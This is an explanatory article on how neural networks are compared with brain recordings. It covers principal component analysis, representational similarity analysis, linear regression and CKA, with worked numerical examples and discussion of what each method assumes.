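# Comparing neural networks with brains: representational similarity analysis, principal component analysis and linear regression, and what they assume

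## What is being compared when a neural network is compared with a brain?

An artificial neural network is a computer program built from many simple units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes on a number. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs some task, such as naming the object in a photograph. Animal brains perform many of the same tasks, and since about 2014 neuroscientists have used trained networks as candidate models of the brain, especially of the visual system. To test such a model, they present the same stimuli (pictures, film clips, sentences, sounds) to the network and to a person or an animal, record the activity inside both, and measure how closely the two sets of recordings agree.

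Recordings from a network and a brain don't match up one to one, so researchers compare them with a statistical tool, usually principal component analysis (PCA), representational similarity analysis (RSA) or linear regression. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues observe in *Representation biases* (2025) that all three tend to use the amount of variation a signal causes as a measure of its importance.

### One experiment from start to finish

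*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 networks with the brains of ten people. The brain data came from an existing dataset, BOLD Moments, for which each person watched 1,102 three-second film clips in an MRI scanner, 1,000 of them three times and the other 102 ten times. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes where neurons have been active, and gives one measurement for each small block of tissue, or voxel. The dataset records the size of each voxel's response to a clip as one number, and Höfling and colleagues averaged these numbers over the repetitions. The result is a table for each person, with a row for every clip and a column for every voxel.

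The networks received the same clips. Image networks processed each frame separately and video networks processed the whole clip, and the researchers averaged the activity of both over time. They recorded activity from up to 15 layers in each network, then used random projection to reduce each layer's response to a clip to 5,919 numbers. Each number is a randomly weighted sum of the units' activities, and the projection roughly preserves the distances between patterns. Each layer of each network therefore also yields a table, with the same clips as rows and 5,919 columns.

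The researchers then compared each network with the brain, one region at a time. For RSA, they computed how much the region's activity differed between each pair of clips, did the same for the network, and correlated the two sets of differences. For regression, they fitted a weighted sum of the network's columns to each voxel's responses to the 1,000 clips, then used the weights to predict its responses to the 102 held-out clips. For each region, they picked the network layer that did best on the 1,000 clips and reported its score on the 102. V-JEPA 2, a family of networks that learn from unlabelled video, scored highest across visual cortex on both measures, though networks of quite different design came close.

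Every step after recording uses the two tables. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, write such a table as a matrix U with K rows, one per stimulus, and P columns, one per measured unit. Each row is an activity pattern, the responses of all the units to one stimulus, and each column is an activity profile, the responses of one unit to all the stimuli. Comparing rows shows which stimuli evoke similar activity, and comparing columns shows which units have similar preferences.

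### What a unit is, and why the columns do not match

The columns stand for different things in different experiments. In fMRI, each column is a voxel, which is from under one to about four millimetres wide and contains a great many neurons. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe a voxel's response as a mixture of neuronal firing and electrical activity too weak to cause firing, averaged over nearby tissue and over time. The scanner measures this activity indirectly, through the blood supply.

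Electrodes record at a scale much closer to the single cell, though one site may pick up several neighbouring neurons. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) implanted electrode arrays in two macaque monkeys. They recorded from 168 sites in inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects, and from 128 sites in V4, an intermediate area that supplies much of IT's input. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, and the entry in the table is the site's average firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image came on. Coverage is limited, since a few hundred sites are a tiny sample of the neurons in an area.

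Each unit in a network layer is a number in the program. The researcher can read all of these numbers, and a unit's number is usually the same each time the same stimulus is presented.

The rows of the two tables match because the experimenter chose the stimuli, but nothing similar matches the columns, which are network units in one table and recording sites or voxels in the other. The final network in the monkey study had 1,250 units in its top layer, compared with 168 recorded IT sites, and there is no reason any particular unit should have a counterpart among the sites. A voxel pools many neurons, so it may have no single counterpart in a network. Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out that even between two people, a mapping between voxels of the same region is hard to establish and generally takes a separate set of data.

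PCA works on one table at a time and replaces its columns with a few new ones, called principal components. Each component is a weighted sum of the original columns, chosen to capture as much as possible of the variation that earlier components left out. Researchers can then compare how the stimuli spread out along the leading components of each system, without matching units in one system to units in the other.

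RSA turns each table into a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), which lists the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of stimuli. Both RDMs have the same stimuli as rows and columns, so a researcher can correlate them entry by entry even if the two systems have different numbers of units.

Linear regression keeps the columns and estimates the correspondence between them from the data. It finds the weighted sum of network units that best fits each voxel's or neuron's responses to some of the stimuli. The score, called linear predictivity, measures how well those weights predict responses to the remaining stimuli.

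### The basic terms, with a worked example

A *feature* is a property of the stimulus that a system may compute, such as its colour or whether two shapes differ. A *computation* is a system's mapping from stimuli to outputs, described in terms of features. For example, a network that outputs "yes" exactly when two shapes differ computes whether they differ, whatever its internal activity looks like.

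Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen call activity a *representation* when it carries information that downstream neurons use in a way that contributes to behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues adopt a working test with two parts: one can reliably read the information from the activity, and intervening on the activity changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. Comparing two tables involves no intervention, so it can bear on the first part of the test but leaves the second open.

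*Variance* is the average squared distance of responses from their mean, and it measures how much they vary across stimuli. *Variance explained* is the share of that variance that a feature or another system can predict. For example, suppose a neuron responds to four photographs, two with a face and two without. If the feature is whether a photograph shows a face, the predicted response to each photograph is the average response to the photographs in its group.

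| Photograph | Face? | Response (spikes per second) | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 2 | no | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | yes | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| 4 | yes | 10 | 8 | 2 |

The mean response is 6, so the variance is (16 + 0 + 0 + 16) / 4 = 8. The squared errors average 4, so the face feature explains 1 − 4/8, or 50%, of the variance. This calculation overestimates how well the feature predicts responses, because it fits and scores the predictions on the same four photographs. Testing on held-out stimuli guards against that.

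Now suppose the experimenter shows each photograph many times. The neuron's response varies between repeats, and from this spread the experimenter estimates that 2 of the 8 units of variance are noise that remains after averaging. No model whose only input is the stimulus can predict those 2 units, so the best attainable score is 6/8, or 75%. This score is called the *noise ceiling*. The face feature explains two thirds of the 6 units that such a model could explain.

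It matters whether a paper reports a percentage of the total variance or of the explainable variance. The main figure Yamins and colleagues report for IT, 48.5%, is a percentage of the explainable variance, which corrects for each site's trial-to-trial variability.

Researchers can also estimate a ceiling from other brains. Höfling and colleagues computed two reference scores this way. For the lower one, they used one person's brain region to predict another's, over 50 pairs of people. For the higher one, they used the average of nine people to predict the tenth. The second score is higher partly because averaging removes noise from the predictor. Lampinen and colleagues object to calling such a reference a *noise* ceiling, because the activity that one brain fails to predict in another may include part of the computation, not only noise.

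### Where the methods came from

RSA was developed to deal with the mismatch of columns. In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed comparing RDMs instead of activity patterns to relate brain recordings, behaviour and computational models to one another. They took the idea from psychology, where researchers had long inferred the layout of mental representations from people's judgements of similarity. They demonstrated the method by comparing RDMs from fMRI recordings of early visual cortex and the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, with RDMs from computational models ranging from simple to complex.

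The regression approach became prominent through the 2014 monkey study. Yamins and colleagues tested thousands of candidate networks on 5,760 images of objects from eight categories, placed on unrelated backgrounds. The better a network categorised the objects, the better a weighted sum of its outputs predicted IT, with a correlation of 0.78 among networks tuned for categorisation. The team then built a larger network that matched human performance on the recognition tasks. Its top layer gave the 48.5% figure, which is the median over IT sites and nearly double the score of the best earlier model. The layer below predicted V4 best, at 51.7%. The team used brain data only to fit the final regression weights, not to build the network. According to the survey of the field in *STSBench*, later studies found a similar ordering along the whole pathway, with early layers predicting the first visual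 area (V1) and later layers predicting V4 and IT.

Also in 2014, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte stated their conclusion in the title of their paper, *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*. "Supervised" here means trained with labelled examples. In *How can deep learning advance computational modeling of sensory information processing?*, Thompson, Bengio and colleagues (2018) list this paper among the studies that brought deep networks into regression and RSA analyses of vision.

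Scoring networks on their similarity to brains then became an ongoing competition. Schrimpf and colleagues introduced Brain-Score in 2018 and published another paper on it in 2020. Höfling and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale platform for such evaluations. It started with still images and the object-recognition pathway and later added language regions.

### Prediction, ranking, and the claim of a shared computation

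How much a score like 48.5% matters depends on its purpose. If the aim is to predict brain activity, the score on held-out images is the evidence of success, and it isn't necessary to know how the network arrives at its predictions. Some researchers deliberately draw no further conclusions from the score. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* trained networks directly on fMRI responses and used predictive accuracy only to check that the networks were sound. It then used other methods to find out what the voxels respond to.

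Ranking models requires the further assumption that a gap between two scores reflects a difference in how closely the models resemble the brain. The gap might instead reflect the choice of images or measure. Höfling and colleagues cite earlier work in which different measures ranked the same networks differently, so the assumption needs defending in each case.

The most ambitious claim is that the network and the brain compute in the same way. Yamins and colleagues went part of the way towards this when they suggested that optimisation for performance had shaped the brain's own mechanisms. Besides the network's own score, they had a control in which a hypothetical observer with perfect knowledge of every object's category predicted IT considerably less well than the network did. This is good evidence, but it rules out only one rival explanation, that anything good at categorising would have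 matched IT equally well.

Thompson and colleagues argue that a good prediction shows that a model and a brain region share information, but leaves open the form in which the region represents it. The same number can likewise be written as 37 or XXXVII. Their example is the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a short list of numbers that engineers often use to summarise a sound's spectrum. A linear classifier can work out musical genre from these coefficients, although they do not themselves describe genre. If the coefficients predict activity in an auditory region, the region may encode something like the coefficients, or genre, or some other property that a weighted sum of the coefficients can recover. The regression succeeds in each case, so a good prediction score cannot rule any of them out.

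A claim of shared computation therefore requires that a system computing differently would have scored lower. It also requires that nothing essential lies in the variance the model fails to explain, which was about half of the explainable variance in IT. When Yamins and colleagues used the network to predict the whole recorded population, the RDM of the predicted responses came close to the noise ceiling, and they inferred that much of the unexplained variance may not matter for recognising objects. But a signal that varies little also has little effect on the distances in an RDM, so the inference holds only if such signals are unimportant.

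## What does principal component analysis keep, and what does it discard?

Principal component analysis orders the signals in a table from the one that varies most to the one that varies least. Karl Pearson introduced the method in 1901 and Harold Hotelling formalised it in 1933, according to *A review of decomposition methods for brain states estimation*.

### The procedure on a small example

Suppose a system has two units and responds to four stimuli. Each unit responds to both colour and shape, but colour changes the activity pattern much more than shape does. The last two columns of the table are the output of PCA.

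| Stimulus | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 12.94 | 11.53 | 3.16 | 1 |
| Red circle | 11.53 | 12.94 | 3.16 | −1 |
| Green square | 8.47 | 7.06 | −3.16 | 1 |
| Green circle | 7.06 | 8.47 | −3.16 | −1 |

1. Centre the table. Subtract each column's mean, here 10 for both units. Call the result X, with K rows.
2. Form the covariance matrix, C = XᵀX / K. Its diagonal holds each unit's variance, here 5.5. The other entries hold the covariance of each pair of units, which is the average product of their centred responses, here 4.5.
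3. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of C. An eigenvector is a direction v that C stretches without turning, so that Cv = λv. If v has length 1, the eigenvalue λ is the variance of the responses along v. Here (1, 1)/√2 has eigenvalue 10 and (1, −1)/√2 has eigenvalue 1.
4. Project. Multiply each centred row by an eigenvector and add up, which gives the stimulus a score on that component. For the red square the scores are (2.94 + 1.53)/√2 = 3.16 and (2.94 − 1.53)/√2 = 1.

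The first component is colour and the second is shape. Colour has variance 10 and shape has variance 1, so the first component carries 10/11, or 91%, of the total variance. It contains no information about shape, since the red square and the red circle have the same score on it. A later stage of the system could still recover the shape perfectly by subtracting unit 2's response from unit 1's. If the system's task is to report both features, it needs the second component as much as the first, even though the second carries only 9% of the variance.

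No other linear reconstruction of the table from the same number of components has a smaller squared error than PCA's (Musacchio, 2026, *Sparse component analysis*). But squared error measures the loss in units of activity, so losing the shape entirely counts as losing one unit of variance out of eleven, whatever the system uses shape for.

Researchers often summarise the whole list of eigenvalues, called the spectrum, as an *effective dimensionality*:

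(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The formula gives n when n directions share the variance equally, and 1 when one direction has all of it. For the example, it gives 121/101, or about 1.2, even though the system computes two independent features.

### What the method assumes

The example suits PCA unusually well. Each component is a weighted sum of units, so the method describes straight-line structure and can miss curved structure. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, illustrate this with points that trace the outline of a dinosaur. The outline is a single curved line, yet it has the same principal components as a shapeless cloud.

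Components must also be at right angles to one another, but the directions that represent a system's features need not be. Even when they are, PCA can separate the features only if their variances differ. If shape also had variance 10, every direction in the example would be an eigenvector, so PCA could just as well return mixtures of colour and shape. Musacchio describes a similar failure with two processes that are active at different times, where PCA may return two components that each combine both processes.

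The order of the components also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose one of two units carries only colour, with variance 10, and the other only shape, with variance 1. If the experimenter records the second unit on a scale ten times finer, its variance becomes 100, and shape becomes the first component, with 91% of the total variance. Rescaling each unit's responses to variance 1 removes this dependence, but it also gives a unit that is mostly noise the same weight as one that is mostly signal.

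Ordinary PCA does not distinguish noise from other variance. Adding independent noise of variance 2 to both units in the original example would raise the eigenvalues to 12 and 3, and an experimenter could not tell from these values alone that noise makes up two thirds of the second. Cross-validated PCA corrects for this by using repeated presentations of the same stimuli. The experimenter finds the directions from one presentation and projects both presentations onto them. For each direction, the experimenter then multiplies each stimulus's two scores and averages the products across stimuli. Noise that is independent between presentations cancels on average, which leaves 10 and 1.

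### Where it enters comparisons of networks and brains

The most familiar use of PCA is to plot population activity on the first two or three components. These plots can omit a feature that the system computes correctly, as happened with a network in Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. PCA can also prepare data for another analysis. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* used only the first six principal components of its recordings in jPCA, a method that finds rotating patterns in activity over time.

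Researchers also use PCA to shrink a network layer before regression, because a layer may have many more units than the experiment has stimuli. The regression can then use only the components that were kept. In the example, the two units together perfectly predict a voxel that responds to shape alone, but the first component explains none of its variance. If only that component were kept, the voxel would score poorly even though the layer contained the information needed to predict it.

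Some comparison methods have the reduction built in. SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis), introduced in 2017, first discards each system's low-variance components, then looks for weighted sums of the rest that correlate across the two systems. Any such method needs a cut-off for which components to keep. In the example, keeping enough components to account for 90% of the variance would keep colour and drop shape, so a second system with the same colour signal and no shape signal would match perfectly.

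### What the small components contain in real brains

How much a cut-off loses depends on how quickly the eigenvalues fall. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, measured how quickly they fall in the visual cortex of awake mice. Their published data, *Recordings of 10,000 neurons in visual cortex* (2018), cover about ten thousand simultaneously recorded neurons and 2,800 natural images. The mice saw each image at least twice, so the team could use cross-validated PCA to separate responses to the images from other activity.

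The variance of the nth component fell slowly, roughly as 1/n. If 2,800 components followed this pattern exactly, the first ten would hold about 34% of the variance and the first hundred about 61%. The pattern persisted after the team processed the images to remove the power-law spectrum found in natural images, which could otherwise have explained it. Stringer and colleagues relate the pattern to a trade-off between the information a population encodes, which is greatest when its responses are high-dimensional and uncorrelated, and its robustness, which is greatest when they are lower-dimensional and correlated.

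The number of stimuli limits how many dimensions principal component analysis can find. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reports that the same recordings gave a linear dimensionality of about 30 for sets of 32 stimuli and about 1,000 for the 2,800 images. After centring, a table with one row for each of 32 stimuli has at most 31 dimensions, so an experiment with few stimuli can make neural activity look lower-dimensional than it is.

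The exact exponent is less certain than the general finding that there are many small signals. In *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Pospisil and Pillow (2024) warn that spectra are hard to estimate from noisy responses, particularly when there are more neurons than trials. They developed new estimators to re-examine the mouse result. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* also found an exponent close to one in macaques, but from only 166 neurons.

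In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025) analyzed fMRI responses to about 10,000 natural scenes per person. They compared two sets of responses to the same images, either from one person who saw the images twice or from two people. They used some of the images to learn the rotations that best align the two sets, then measured how strongly the sets varied together along each aligned dimension on held-out images. This measure has an expected value of zero if activity is unrelated to the images, and it did fall to zero when they shuffled the image labels.

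Within a person, this shared variance fell as about n^−1.6 over nearly four orders of magnitude in n. The researchers averaged over wide bins of components to cover that range, so the evidence in the tail is about groups of dimensions, not individual dimensions. Between people, they used 766 images that everyone had seen at least twice and found an exponent of about −1.5 over slightly more than two orders of magnitude. When they matched brains by anatomy alone, without the learned rotations, they could detect only about ten shared dimensions.

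Gauthaman and colleagues caution against comparing their exponents with those from the mouse study, because the two studies used different estimators. They also say that another slowly decaying curve might fit as well as a power law, and that a non-linear method might describe the same activity with fewer dimensions.

They conclude that the effective dimensionality of visual cortex is ill-defined and that estimates of it probably reflect the size of the dataset. The formula above supports this for a 1/n spectrum, where it gives about 34 with 1,000 components and 58 with 10,000. With an exponent of −1.6, the result levels off at about 4.5 as components are added, because the first ten hold over 80% of the variance. But 4.5 would be just as misleading as a count of dimensions, because the held-out images show signal far beyond the fifth component.

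So a small component need not be noise or a quirk of one person's brain. Because people share these components, Gauthaman and colleagues infer that the whole spectrum contributes to the sensory code. Their data do not show that the brain uses the small components, since they did not intervene on the activity or relate those components to behaviour. A frontal region outside the visual system had a spectrum of similar shape, though about ten times weaker, so the slope of the spectrum alone does not indicate visual processing.

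### Waves that smooth data produce

PCA can also mislead by producing large components with a striking pattern that corresponds to nothing in the system. Maxwell Shinn described the best-known case in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). As Dyer and Kording recount, he showed that oscillation-like components arise when the data are merely smooth in time or space, or consist of brief signals shifted relative to one another.

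The reason lies in the covariance matrix. If the table's columns are successive moments and its rows are separate recordings, this matrix holds the covariance between each pair of moments. In smooth data, the covariance is high for moments close together and fades as the gap grows. Multiplying a time course by such a matrix replaces the value at each moment with a weighted sum of the values around it. If the weights depend only on the gap, a sine wave comes out rescaled but otherwise unchanged, so it is an eigenvector of the matrix. This is exact if the recording loops back on itself and approximate if the recording is long. Local averaging flattens fast waves more than slow ones, so the slow waves have the largest eigenvalues and are the first principal components.

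Small shifts in timing can produce wave-like components by a different mechanism. If a response f(t) arrives late by a small amount δ, it becomes approximately f(t) − δf′(t), where f′ is its rate of change, so variation in timing adds variance along f′. For a response that rises and falls once, f′ is positive, then negative, then returns to zero, much like one cycle of a wave. *How does neural activity encode spontaneous motor behavior in zebrafish larvae?* (2020) attributes wave-like components in its recordings to small offsets of this kind.

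A principal component can explain a large share of the variance even when the data come from a random process. When a random walk takes independent steps in a space of many dimensions, its projections onto the principal components are cosine waves over time, and the nth eigenvalue is proportional to 1/n². The first component explains 6/π², or about 61%, of the variance.

One defence is to shuffle the data and see whether the pattern survives, as a comment on *the purposeful drunkard*, a forum post about PCA of random walks, recommends. But scrambling the time points would destroy the data's smoothness, so phantom waves would disappear from the shuffled data and be mistaken for real ones. In *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics*, Lebedev and colleagues (2019) used a better shuffle to reanalyse a well-known set of recordings in which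 population activity appears to rotate during reaching. They shuffled the experimental conditions separately for each neuron, which kept each time course intact but broke the match between neurons in any given condition. The rotations remained, so they did not depend on neurons coordinating their responses to particular conditions.

This problem mostly affects data that vary along a continuum, such as time, position or the angle of a line. Unrelated photographs have no natural order as rows in a table, but voxels do have positions. Gauthaman and colleagues found that their leading components vary over large distances across the cortex and later ones over progressively shorter distances. Smoothness alone would tend to produce that ordering, but it would not make the components respond reliably to held-out images.

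Some of the waves that PCA finds reflect real structure in the data. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) applied PCA to the internal activity of networks trained on nuclear physics data and compared the results with Shinn's phantoms, in which each component has a separate frequency and the slowest comes first. The first two components for proton number showed both a periodic pattern and a split between even and odd numbers. Alternating between even and odd is the fastest possible variation along a list of whole numbers, so it would have appeared last if the components had come from smoothness alone.

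## How does representational similarity analysis work, and what does it assume?

Principal component analysis describes one system at a time, whereas representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems through their representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs).

### The steps

1. Compute the distance between one system's activity patterns for every pair of stimuli, and enter the distances in that system's RDM.
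2. Write the entries above the diagonal as a list. The diagonal holds each pattern's distance from itself, which is zero, and the entries below it repeat those above. K stimuli give K(K − 1)/2 distances, so the 102 test clips in the BOLD Moments dataset give 5,151.
3. Do the same for the other system, with the pairs in the same order, and correlate the two lists.

*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes how to build an RDM without recordings, using people's judgements of dissimilarity, how often they confuse two objects, or a hypothesis such as "animals resemble one another more than they resemble tools". RDMs can also be compared across species and instruments. In 2008, Kriegeskorte, Kiani and colleagues used them to compare inferior temporal cortex in monkeys, recorded with electrodes, with the same region in humans, recorded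 with fMRI.

### Four stimuli and two units

Suppose a system has two units, and stimuli A, B, C and D evoke the patterns (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). These patterns are the corners of a square. The squared Euclidean distance between two patterns is the sum of the squared differences between their entries, so it is 1 along each side and 2 along each diagonal.

We can alter the system in two ways. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives the patterns (0,0), (0.71,0.71), (−0.71,0.71) and (0,1.41). Tripling the response of unit 1 instead gives (0,0), (3,0), (0,1) and (3,1).

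| Pair | Original | Rotated | Unit 1 tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and D | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B and C | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B and D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C and D | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Rotation changes every unit's responses but none of the distances, so the rotated system gets a perfect RSA score. Tripling unit 1's responses stretches the square into a long rectangle and lowers the score to about 0.59, the Pearson correlation between the distance lists before and after tripling. To calculate it, we subtract each list's mean, multiply the lists entry by entry and add the products, which gives 6.67. We then divide by the square root of the product of the two lists' sums of squares, √(1.33 × 97.33) = 11.39.

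Yet the tripled system is a linear transform of the original, and dividing unit 1's response by three undoes the change. A weighted sum of units can therefore recover the same stimulus properties from either system. The score falls because RSA compares how strongly each system expresses its features, as well as which features it expresses.

### Choosing a distance

Using plain Euclidean distances (the square roots of those in the table) changes the correlation slightly, to 0.56. Other distance measures differ more fundamentally because they are sensitive to different changes in the activity patterns.

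*Correlation distance* is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two patterns, computed across units. It does not depend on the overall strength of a response. The patterns (1,2,3) and (2,4,6) have a correlation distance of 0, although the squared Euclidean distance between them is 14. Ignoring overall strength is useful if an experimenter regards it as a nuisance, for example because some pictures are brighter than others, but it discards information if the strength itself carries any.

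Correlation distance depends on the baseline, meaning activity common to all stimuli. The patterns (1,2,3) and (3,2,1) have a correlation of −1 and so a distance of 2, the largest possible. If unit 1's response to every stimulus increases by 10, the patterns become (11,2,3) and (13,2,1), and the distance drops to about 0.02. Euclidean distance stays the same, because it depends only on the difference between the patterns. Rotation can also change correlation distances, because the calculation subtracts each pattern's average across units. This removes the part of the pattern that lies along the direction (1,1,1), and a rotation changes that part.

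*Mahalanobis distance* is Euclidean distance after a transform that makes the noise equal in all directions. The simplest version divides each voxel's response by the standard deviation of its noise, so that noisy voxels count for less. The full version also accounts for noise that voxels share, so two voxels that fluctuate together from trial to trial count for less than two that fluctuate independently.

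In the example, suppose unit 1's noise triples along with its signal. The Mahalanobis distances in the two systems are then the same, and the score is perfect again. If the noise stays the same, the distances still differ, which is reasonable because B is now easier to tell from A on a single trial. A typical artificial network has no trial-to-trial noise, so the researcher must choose the scale of its units some other way.

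Researchers have to estimate the noise, which is difficult when voxels outnumber measurements. In *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020) recommend shrinking the estimated covariances between voxels towards zero to stabilise the result.

One can also train a classifier to tell two patterns apart and use its accuracy as the distance. *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (2016) compared this measure with the others in simulations and four fMRI datasets, and found it substantially less reliable. Accuracy counts each answer only as right or wrong, which discards how close the decision was, and it also falls when all the patterns shift together between scanner runs. Correcting for noise shared between voxels made every measure more reliable. However, the case for this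 correction rests on reliability within one person (Ritchie, 2022), and RDMs that are stable within a person do not necessarily agree better between people.

### Why noise inflates distances

Noise makes measured squared distances too large on average. If two stimuli evoke exactly the same pattern, their true distance is zero, but noise makes the measured patterns differ, so the measured distance is positive. In general, the expected measured squared distance is the true squared distance plus the noise variance of the difference, summed over units. Averaging the patterns over M repetitions divides the noise term by M but doesn't remove it.

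If every stimulus has the same noise, the noise adds the same amount to the squared distance between every pair. In the four-stimulus example, suppose noise with a variance of 0.5 remains in each unit's averaged response. The difference between two responses then has a noise variance of 1 in each unit, so the two units together add 2 to every squared distance. The squared sides of the square rise from 1 to 3, and the squared diagonals from 2 to 4. This doesn't affect Pearson correlation, which subtracts the mean of each list.

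Suppose the experimenter discards half of the trials for stimulus A, so that its noise variance is 1. Noise then adds 3 to the expected distances from A and 2 to the others, making them 4, 4, 5, 4, 3 and 3 in the order of the table. A and B now seem as far apart as B and C, although their true squared distance is half as large. The correlation with the true distances is 0.69, even though the underlying patterns haven't changed.

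Cross-validation removes the bias. The experimenter splits the data into independent parts, such as separate scanner runs, and computes the difference between two patterns in each run. The experimenter then multiplies the differences from two runs unit by unit and adds up the products, instead of squaring one difference. Suppose one unit responds equally to two stimuli, but noise produces a difference of 0.4 in run 1 and −0.2 in run 2. Averaging the runs and squaring gives 0.01, while multiplying across runs gives −0.08. Over many such experiments, the squares average to a positive number and the products average to zero, because independent noise is as likely to have opposite signs in the two runs as the same sign. Cross-validated PCA uses the same technique.

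With M runs, the estimate averages over all pairs of different runs:

d = [1 / (M(M − 1))] × Σ δₘ · δₙ, summed over all m ≠ n

Here δₘ is the difference between the two patterns in run m. Diedrichsen and colleagues also divide by the number of units so that regions of different sizes are comparable. Applying the formula after the noise transform described above gives the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance, or *crossnobis*. Its expected value is zero when the two patterns differ only by noise. It can be negative, so it is not strictly a distance. *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* recommends crossnobis over correlation distance and classification accuracy.

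Cross-validation makes the distance estimates less precise. When the true distance is zero, it multiplies the variance of the estimate by M/(M − 1), where M is the number of runs, so the variance doubles with two runs and rises by 11% with ten.

Diedrichsen and colleagues tested whether the bias can change a conclusion. They simulated pure noise for four stimuli, with a small correlation of 0.15 between the noise for neighbouring stimuli, as might arise in fMRI if the stimuli always appeared in the same order. They then compared two models that grouped the stimuli into different pairs. With ordinary distances and Pearson correlation, the model that paired neighbouring stimuli fit better about 77% of the time. With cross-validated distances, each model fit better half the time. But when the simulated data contained a signal and the noise was independent between stimuli, ordinary distances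 identified the correct model more often than cross-validated ones. Cross-validated distances can still do better with independent noise if the models differ in how large their distances are relative to zero, because zero is meaningful for cross-validated distances.

fMRI experiments often do have such noise. The blood response is slow, so responses to successive stimuli overlap, and researchers usually separate them by regression. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, showed that comparing patterns estimated this way puts spurious structure into the similarity matrix.

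### Choosing how to compare the two lists

The choice of comparison depends on how literally one takes a model's predicted distances. Applied to the original and tripled systems, the common measures give quite different scores:

| Comparison | Score | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.59 | the zero point and the overall scale |
| Spearman correlation | 0.87 | everything except rank order |
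| Kendall's τ-a | 0.53 | everything except rank order |
| Cosine | 0.91 | the overall scale |
| Whitened cosine | 0.78 | the overall scale |

*Spearman correlation* replaces the distances with their ranks. Nili and colleagues recommend ranks in general because fMRI may distort neural distances in a non-linear way, so a correct model of the neurons might predict only the order of the measured distances. In the example, Spearman correlation is high because the two diagonals remain the longest distances after tripling, and the ranks don't depend on how much longer they are than the sides.

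A model that predicts only whether two objects share a category assigns the same distance to many pairs of objects. Spearman correlation can favour such a model over the true one, which predicts an order for every pair of distances and gets some wrong because of noise. Nili and colleagues prefer *Kendall's τ-a* when a model predicts ties. It equals the number of pairs of distances that the two lists order alike minus the number they order oppositely, all divided by the total number of pairs, including tied ones. In the example, the lists order 8 of the 15 pairs alike and none oppositely, so the score is 8/15.

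*Cosine similarity* is Pearson correlation without subtracting the means, so it uses the meaningful zero in cross-validated distances. Suppose one model predicts that distances between categories are twice those within categories, and another predicts that they are four times as large. Cosine similarity can distinguish these models, but Pearson correlation can't, because the predictions become identical once the mean is subtracted and scale is ignored. With ordinary distances, however, noise shifts the zero, and cosine similarity doesn't correct for this.

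Every measure in the table except the *whitened cosine* treats the distances as separate pieces of evidence. They aren't, because noise in the pattern for A affects every distance from A. Diedrichsen and colleagues calculate that, even with equal and independent noise for each stimulus, two estimated distances that share a stimulus have a correlation of 0.25. The consequences grow with the number of stimuli. With 40 stimuli, the average of all the distances is 40 times as variable as most other aspects of the RDM, yet ordinary cosine similarity gives it equal weight. Their whitened version corrects for this:

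dᵀV⁻¹m / √(dᵀV⁻¹d × mᵀV⁻¹m)

Here d is the list of measured distances, m the list the model predicts, and V the covariance of the estimated distances, computed as if all true distances were zero. In simulations based on three published fMRI experiments, RSA picked the model that had generated the data substantially more often with whitening, and its accuracy was often close to the theoretical optimum.

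Both kinds of cosine tend to be high, which can be misleading, so Diedrichsen and colleagues suggest comparing every model with a null model in which all stimuli are equally far apart. In the example, this null model scores 0.86 against the tripled system on the ordinary cosine and 0.64 on the whitened one, which makes the original system's 0.91 much less impressive than it would seem alone.

In real data, the choice of measure sometimes matters little. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) used correlation distance and Pearson correlation to measure how closely visual and language networks matched many areas of the human brain. Replacing Pearson with Spearman correlation gave results that correlated at 0.99 with the originals across areas. Replacing the whole procedure with centred kernel alignment (CKA) lowered that correlation to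 0.91, with weaker alignment in early visual cortex and stronger alignment in a region further along. The paper attributes these differences to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components.

### Centred kernel alignment

CKA developed in machine learning, largely apart from RSA. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, credits the method to a 2019 paper by Kornblith and colleagues and lists it among the most widely used. Let X and Y be the two activity tables, with the same stimuli as rows, and subtract the mean of each column. Linear CKA is then

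CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

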